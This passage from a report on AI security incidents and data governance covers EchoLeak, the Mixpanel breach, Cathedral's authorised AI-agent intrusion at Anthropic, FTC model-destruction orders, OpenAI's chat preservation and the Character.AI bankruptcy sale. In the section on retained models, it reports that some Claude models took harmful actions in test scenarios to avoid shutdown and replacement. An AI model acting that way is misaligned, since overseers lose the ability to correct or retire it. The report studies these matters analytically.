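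It is unknown how long the flaw existed before anyone noticed it. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, according to Windows Central. Customers could read about it in June, when Microsoft published an advisory rating it critical. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers and that customers didn't need to do anything.

Microsoft met the duty to supply a security update, and the update reached everyone without thousands of IT departments having to install it. But the repair took about four months, and ETSI sets no deadline that this exceeded. During that time, customers relied on an assistant with a critical flaw, apparently without knowing.

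Microsoft's silence until the repair was probably reasonable, because customers could have done little with a warning except restrict Copilot or switch it off. ETSI's requirement to announce unresolved threats probably wouldn't have applied either, since Microsoft was able to resolve this one. But silence becomes harder to justify as the months pass, because a criminal might find the same flaw, and ETSI doesn't specify how long a repair can take before the threat counts as unresolved.

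Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. This is reassuring if Microsoft's logs would have recorded one. EchoLeak required no click, so victims would have had nothing to notice or report.

### A breach at OpenAI's analytics supplier

Mixpanel is an analytics company that OpenAI used to study how people navigated the website for its API customers. In November 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. The attack started with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

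The stolen data included people's names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and the browsers they used. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that the attacker didn't get any chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November by its own account, or 9 November by OpenAI's. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI the affected dataset. OpenAI therefore waited at least 16 days after the discovery to learn whose details were stolen. In *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack on analytics firm*, Paganini (2025) criticised Mixpanel for playing down the breach.

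OpenAI published its notice the day after it received the data and began contacting the affected people directly. The notice specified what the thief had and hadn't taken, and warned readers to expect convincing fake e-mails. But in the original text, which OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces, OpenAI wrongly stated that the breach hadn't affected ChatGPT users. On 19 December, it corrected the notice to include a limited number who had sent in help requests or logged in to the API website. OpenAI maintains that it had identified and notified all of them at the same time as everyone else. If so, the error did little harm, although a ChatGPT user who had read the public notice might have mistaken the genuine e-mail for a scam.

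OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services, ended the relationship and began stricter reviews of its other suppliers. Its notice doesn't mention whether Mixpanel deleted the data it still held.

OpenAI notified its users of the incident, which the ETSI standard does not explicitly require. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI and Mixpanel met the GDPR's deadlines. If the controller's 72-hour period began when OpenAI received the dataset, OpenAI notified users well within it. The period may have ended earlier if Mixpanel's first message already made a personal data breach reasonably certain, but OpenAI has not given the date of that message. As a processor, Mixpanel had to tell OpenAI without undue delay, and 16 days was a long time to take to provide a list of the people affected.

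OpenAI could also have made the breach less serious by sending the analytics company random user numbers instead of names and e-mail addresses, which are probably unnecessary for counting visits. The retailer should check what the analytics tool on its own chatbot page collects, since such a tool is easy to leave out of an inventory of AI assets.

### An authorised break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems, under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and other news articles reported that the agents got in through third-party software. The agents accessed meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models.

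The most detailed account is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relays the Washington Post's reporting. According to Anthropic, Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to the commercial tools. The systems it reached held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Cathedral didn't reach conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or model weights.

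An Anthropic spokesperson told the Post that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The spokesperson's account does not establish how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives 26 October as the date of public disclosure. Cathedral had reported its findings to Anthropic earlier that month and had also notified the software vendors. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it. None of the accounts mentions notifying the people whose contact details were in the systems. Nobody has published the vendors' names, so other companies that use the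 same tools can't tell from the news whether they were exposed.

The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was. In its draft report, Cathedral treats it as a warning, because weaknesses in everyday office software were enough to get inside one of the most advanced AI companies. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

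Both have reasons to present the story their way, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The best outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, who reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he considered third-party connections a hard problem for everyone. His judgement seems about right, since salary records and internal messages are valuable to a spy even if the weights are safe.

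Anthropic gave outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, as ETSI requires, and its monitoring and response worked at least in part. Whether data protection law required it to notify people depends on the risk to them. If Cathedral looked at a few records and kept nothing, the risk is low. Anthropic can't fully assess that risk without knowing what the agents opened, so the dispute over whether Cathedral disclosed all its activity affects the notification question as well as the companies' reputations.

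### Who noticed first, and where the weak points were

| Incident | Who noticed | Time until the company responsible for the service knew | Time from then until a public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 days | About 2 days |
| Worse answers from Claude | Users | About 3 weeks until it investigated | About 2 weeks |
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Unknown | About 5 months |
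| Mixpanel | Mixpanel | Up to 17 days to receive the data | 1 day |
| Cathedral's intrusion | Anthropic's monitoring, in part, and Cathedral | Unknown for the whole intrusion | Less than four weeks |

Users were good at noticing changed answers, but they could not have noticed EchoLeak or the data thefts, which left their screens looking normal. A retailer that relies on complaints will therefore hear about a rude or muddled chatbot fairly soon, but may never hear that someone is copying order records.

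The two faults in answers also suggest that a large fault is easier to catch than a small one. OpenAI's update went to everybody and took a weekend to diagnose, while Anthropic's first fault affected fewer than one request in 100 for most of August. The retailer could run 50 fixed test questions through its chatbot every day, but at that rate fewer than one per run would have been misrouted on average, compared with about eight in the worst hour. It would also need to send each question in a separate session, because otherwise all 50 might reach the same server.

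Suppliers were the weak point for OpenAI in the Mixpanel breach and for Anthropic in Cathedral's intrusion. In April 2026, Anthropic was also investigating a report that outsiders had reached its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model through a supplier's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The attackers in the Mixpanel and Cathedral cases didn't have to fool a language model, so securing only the AI parts of a service leaves attackers an easier route. The other three faults were in the companies' own products, but for a retailer that rents a model or an assistant, they would also be supplier faults, and the retailer couldn't have repaired any of them itself.

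OpenAI and Anthropic both made their quickest repairs by going back to an earlier version, which supports keeping an old version for a while before deleting it. OpenAI's first Mixpanel notice left out some of the people affected, and Anthropic's first notice about Sonnet 4 left out the worst hour. Early notices are still useful if the company corrects them as openly as it published them.

### Incidents that never become public cases

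Published incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample. Security researchers have a professional reason to publicise what they find, and a fault in ChatGPT can draw complaints from millions of people. A shop whose chatbot leaks 12 orders may fix the fault without telling anyone, or may never find out. The five cases therefore can't show how often AI systems fail, or whether users usually notice before the company does. The detection times are probably also shorter than is typical, because they leave out faults that nobody has detected.

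Looking only at public cases can make developers seem to fix more flaws than they do. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for all five flaws that the researchers had publicly identified, but many of the dozens they had reported privately still had no fix.

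The companies also wrote much of the evidence themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable, but each chose which details to include, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. For example, Anthropic says it never lowers Claude's quality because of demand. The faults it describes explain the complaints well enough on their own, but customers can't check the claim.

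## Cases in which data or models were ordered destroyed, kept or sold

American regulators have made several companies destroy models, and in 2025 a court made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted. In December 2026, a bankruptcy court in Delaware was about to decide whether Character.AI could sell its users' chats along with its models.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to delete models it built on unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers also call such an order algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders to give up illegal profits. The first required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy data from Facebook users and the algorithms it had built with that data, according to *FTC Sanctions WW International for exploiting children’s personal data*.

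The better-known precedent is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to destroy the facial recognition models, which the order calls "Affected Work Product".

In 2022 the FTC used the same term in a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. According to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*, they had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and illegally collected their health data. The companies also paid $1.5 million. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) quotes the settlement's definition, which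 is almost identical to Everalbum's.

The third case involved Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned the company from using the technology in shops or online for five years and set a shorter deadline for deletion.

| Company | Models it had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
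| Everalbum | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric data from Ever's users | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo | The same, for personal information collected from children through Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from its facial recognition photos and videos | 45 days | Sworn statement |

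Because "in part" has no minimum, a single customer's photo would be enough to require destroying a model. Everalbum could keep the numerical descriptions of people's faces if those people later consented, but it had to destroy any model trained on their pictures regardless of consent.

Everalbum could keep material that another law or court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. It then had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, destroy the material within 30 days after the obligation ended, and also swear that it had done so. ETSI's disposal rules would be clearer with a similar clause.

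The FTC continued to use this remedy after WW. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully. In 2024 it required the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing data it had passed to a subsidiary and any algorithms the subsidiary had derived from that data.

### Whether destroying a model is a good remedy

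A company that collects data illegally usually wants it to build something. If the company has to delete photos but can keep the facial recognition model it trained on them, it loses very little. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, who compared making companies destroy such models to making them give up money they had earned by deceiving customers.

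Fines alone may not deter large companies, which can budget for a fine more easily than for the loss of their main product. The JOLT Digest reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction". He contrasted it with settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept their algorithms.

The most serious objection to ordering a model destroyed is that the order may be disproportionate. Suppose a supplier trained a language model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 10 million came from children's chats it had no right to use. That is one token in a million, but under the Everalbum wording the supplier would have to delete the whole model, and customers would lose every service built on it. The FTC's cases against Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid involved facial recognition and a diet app, so they don't show how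 the agency would treat a general-purpose language model.

A remedy narrower than deleting the whole model is often available. If a supplier used children's chats only in fine-tuning, it can repeat that stage without them and keep the original model. The choice is harder if the chats were in the original training data. European regulators must already consider lesser measures before ordering a company to delete a model. The FTC's orders would be easier to defend for large models if it did the same and required full destruction only where the unlawful data made the model valuable or an attacker could still extract that data.

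A sworn statement of deletion is weak proof, since an inspector can't tell from a model's weights which data went into them. The FTC could demand records from Everalbum and interview its staff, but the order didn't require an outside expert to check the company's servers. The risk of a perjury charge is still a real deterrent, because several engineers would usually know if a company had kept a model it claimed to have destroyed, and any of them could report it.

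Other companies may already have copies. The Everalbum order didn't require the company to pursue them, but the Rite Aid order did. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify every recipient of the photos, videos or resulting models, except government bodies, instruct them to delete everything and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC. This is a clear improvement, but Rite Aid couldn't force a recipient to comply, and the method wouldn't work for a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

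A second model trained on the first one's outputs can also pick up some of what the first one learned. The word "derived" in the Rite Aid order seems broad enough to cover that second model. The phrase "developed … using" in the Everalbum order is less clear, and a company's lawyers would probably argue that it doesn't apply.

### Pirated books destroyed, trained models kept

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, to settle a copyright suit brought by authors over its downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two of those libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model.

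In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. This left the authors who sued with a strong claim over the library but a weak one over the models. The FTC, by contrast, treats the model itself as a benefit of the wrongdoing.

Deleting the files wouldn't remove any text that Anthropic's models had memorised. The settlement released claims only for Anthropic's past conduct and didn't cover what its models output, so an author could still sue if Claude reproduced their book word for word.

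### Chats that OpenAI couldn't delete

On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that the deleted chats might include evidence of people using ChatGPT to read their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might have required it.

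The preservation order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Such an agreement protects data better than a promise to delete it, because a court can suspend a deletion schedule but can't preserve data that was never stored.

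OpenAI explained the order to users on 5 June, about three weeks after it was issued. During those weeks, someone who deleted a chat about an illness would have had good reason to expect it to be erased soon. OpenAI opposed the order as an overreach, but a district judge upheld it in late June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days. But the chats it had already set aside stayed under a legal hold, and it had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified. OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could access the stored chats.

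In a separate dispute over what the publishers could read, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The chats were a sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so the dispute mostly concerned OpenAI's handling of chats that users had not deleted.

The publishers had a legitimate need for evidence, since a company accused of copying shouldn't be able to erase the proof. But the order covered hundreds of millions of people to find the few who had asked for newspaper articles. A random sample of the chats due for deletion would probably have served nearly as well. If 0.1% of chats contained relevant text, a sample of one million would include about 1,000 of them, enough to estimate how common they were.

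If an operator tells users "We delete your chats after 30 days," a court order or law can suddenly make that statement false. Adding "unless a court or law requires us to keep them" keeps it true, and the operator can add a notice if it is required to keep chats.

### Old models that Anthropic chose to keep

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires old models from service because the cost of offering models to customers rises with the number offered, whereas keeping a retired model on a disk is much cheaper.

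Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping retired models. Some users are attached to a particular model, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being shut down and replaced, and Anthropic hoped that making retirement less final would make this less likely. It added, more speculatively, that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

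The research argument is the strongest of these arguments from a security point of view, because someone investigating a backdoor in a new model may need to check whether its predecessor had it too.

Keeping these models means Anthropic has to protect them all indefinitely. A thief who obtained the weights would have unlimited time to extract memorised text. An old model becomes less attractive to steal as better ones become freely available, but the personal details in it don't necessarily become less sensitive. Encrypted offline storage would reduce the risk, but the encryption would have to remain secure for decades.

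The commitment also has no deletion date, unlike the limited archive that would suit a retailer. That may be reasonable for a company with a large security team, but a small operator that copied the policy would accumulate models that nobody had time to guard. A voluntary promise also would not override a model destruction order, or a European regulator's decision that a model unlawfully contained personal data.

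### Character.AI's chats go to auction

A promise that binds a company only while it exists depends on the company's finances. Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court for permission to sell nearly everything it owned, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stores every exchange on its servers. People often talked to the same character for months.

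Users had reason to think these conversations were private. The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. According to a court filing cited by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, one of its chatbots went further and told a user that it wouldn't share anything without explicit permission. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, which made the filing, called the written policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. Before release, an operator should test what its chatbot tells users about the operator's data practices.

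The first bid for the app, models and chats came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. The judge later made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

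*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract signed on 16 November. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed. The sale depended on a court order that let the chats move without further consent and protected the buyer from claims over past conversations. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

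In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and Character.AI had linked them to users' profiles and internet addresses. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to honour requests to delete it. Privacy statutes might still have given some users rights over their data, but those users would have had to enforce them against a new company with no track record.

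The states wanted the court to exclude the most sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that they cited the FTC's model destruction orders. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, the court had already ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who reviews any sale of accounts, chats or AI assets.

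The auction took place on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs the winner, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million, partly for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

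Adult users' accounts and chat histories will move to the buyer, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. Character.AI says the deal is not a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the app running and users will keep their characters and conversations. The court had not approved the sale by 5 December. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

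### Gaps in the protection for minors

Excluding under-18s is a real concession, since the attorneys general had argued that any sale must leave out children's chats. How much it protects them depends on how Character.AI identifies them. The exclusion may miss a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, or someone who wrote to a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18. The announcement refers only to "under-18 users", which could mean users who are under 18 now or users who were under 18 when they wrote. The court should ask for the second meaning, because turning 18 doesn't make a person's earlier conversations less private.

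The bigger gap is that the sale includes the models. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains on users' conversations, so the buyer could receive models trained on the chats that the deal excludes. Jones makes the same objection and argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models.

Character.AI may have records that would let the ombudsman identify the models trained on minors' chats. According to the states' filings, as Jones reports them, the company told its proposed buyer that it had tracked where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are good enough to identify those models, Character.AI could leave them out of the sale or repeat their last stage of training without the chats. An expert could also test the models for memorised conversations if the chats still existed.

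A court or regulator can order a company to destroy its models even if the company is bankrupt. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy when the FTC made it destroy its models. The parties agreed that the usual freeze on claims against a bankrupt company didn't stop the case, because it was an exercise of the government's regulatory power.

### What ETSI's transfer rule would add

Provision 5.5.1-1 covers events like Character.AI's sale, because the company has decided to transfer ownership of its models. Nothing suggests that Character.AI adopted the standard, but the sale is a useful test of whether the provision would protect users.

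Read sensibly, the provision would require Character.AI to delete any copies it has no right to keep after the sale. The company could comply fully and still give the buyer the chats and models of millions of adults without asking them, because the provision does not address consent or what the buyer may do.

The provision also requires the involvement of Data Custodians, but this adds little here because Character.AI is its own Data Custodian. The privacy ombudsman is a much better safeguard because she is independent of the company and reports to the judge. The provision might not apply to Disney's licence at all, since a licensee doesn't normally acquire ownership, even if it receives a copy of the licensed technology.

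The rule would be most useful for the minors' data that remains with the company. Character.AI's announcement doesn't mention what will happen to it. Some of it may be evidence in lawsuits against the company, so deleting it immediately could be unlawful. But a bankrupt company with few staff is poorly placed to protect two million children's conversations. The court could have the company encrypt them, give the key to an independent custodian and set a date for destroying it after the lawsuits end.

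Adults could have more protection too. The buyer could ask each of them, at their next login, whether to transfer their old chats, and delete the chats of anyone who hasn't answered after, say, 90 days. Active users would keep their characters, and people who left the app years ago wouldn't have their conversations passed to a company they have never heard of. This would probably lower the price and leave less for the creditors. Character.AI's pre-auction contract also ruled out obligations the buyer hadn't accepted, so Smirks and Pangs might withdraw if the judge imposed this one. The company has a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, but it might object to the same condition.
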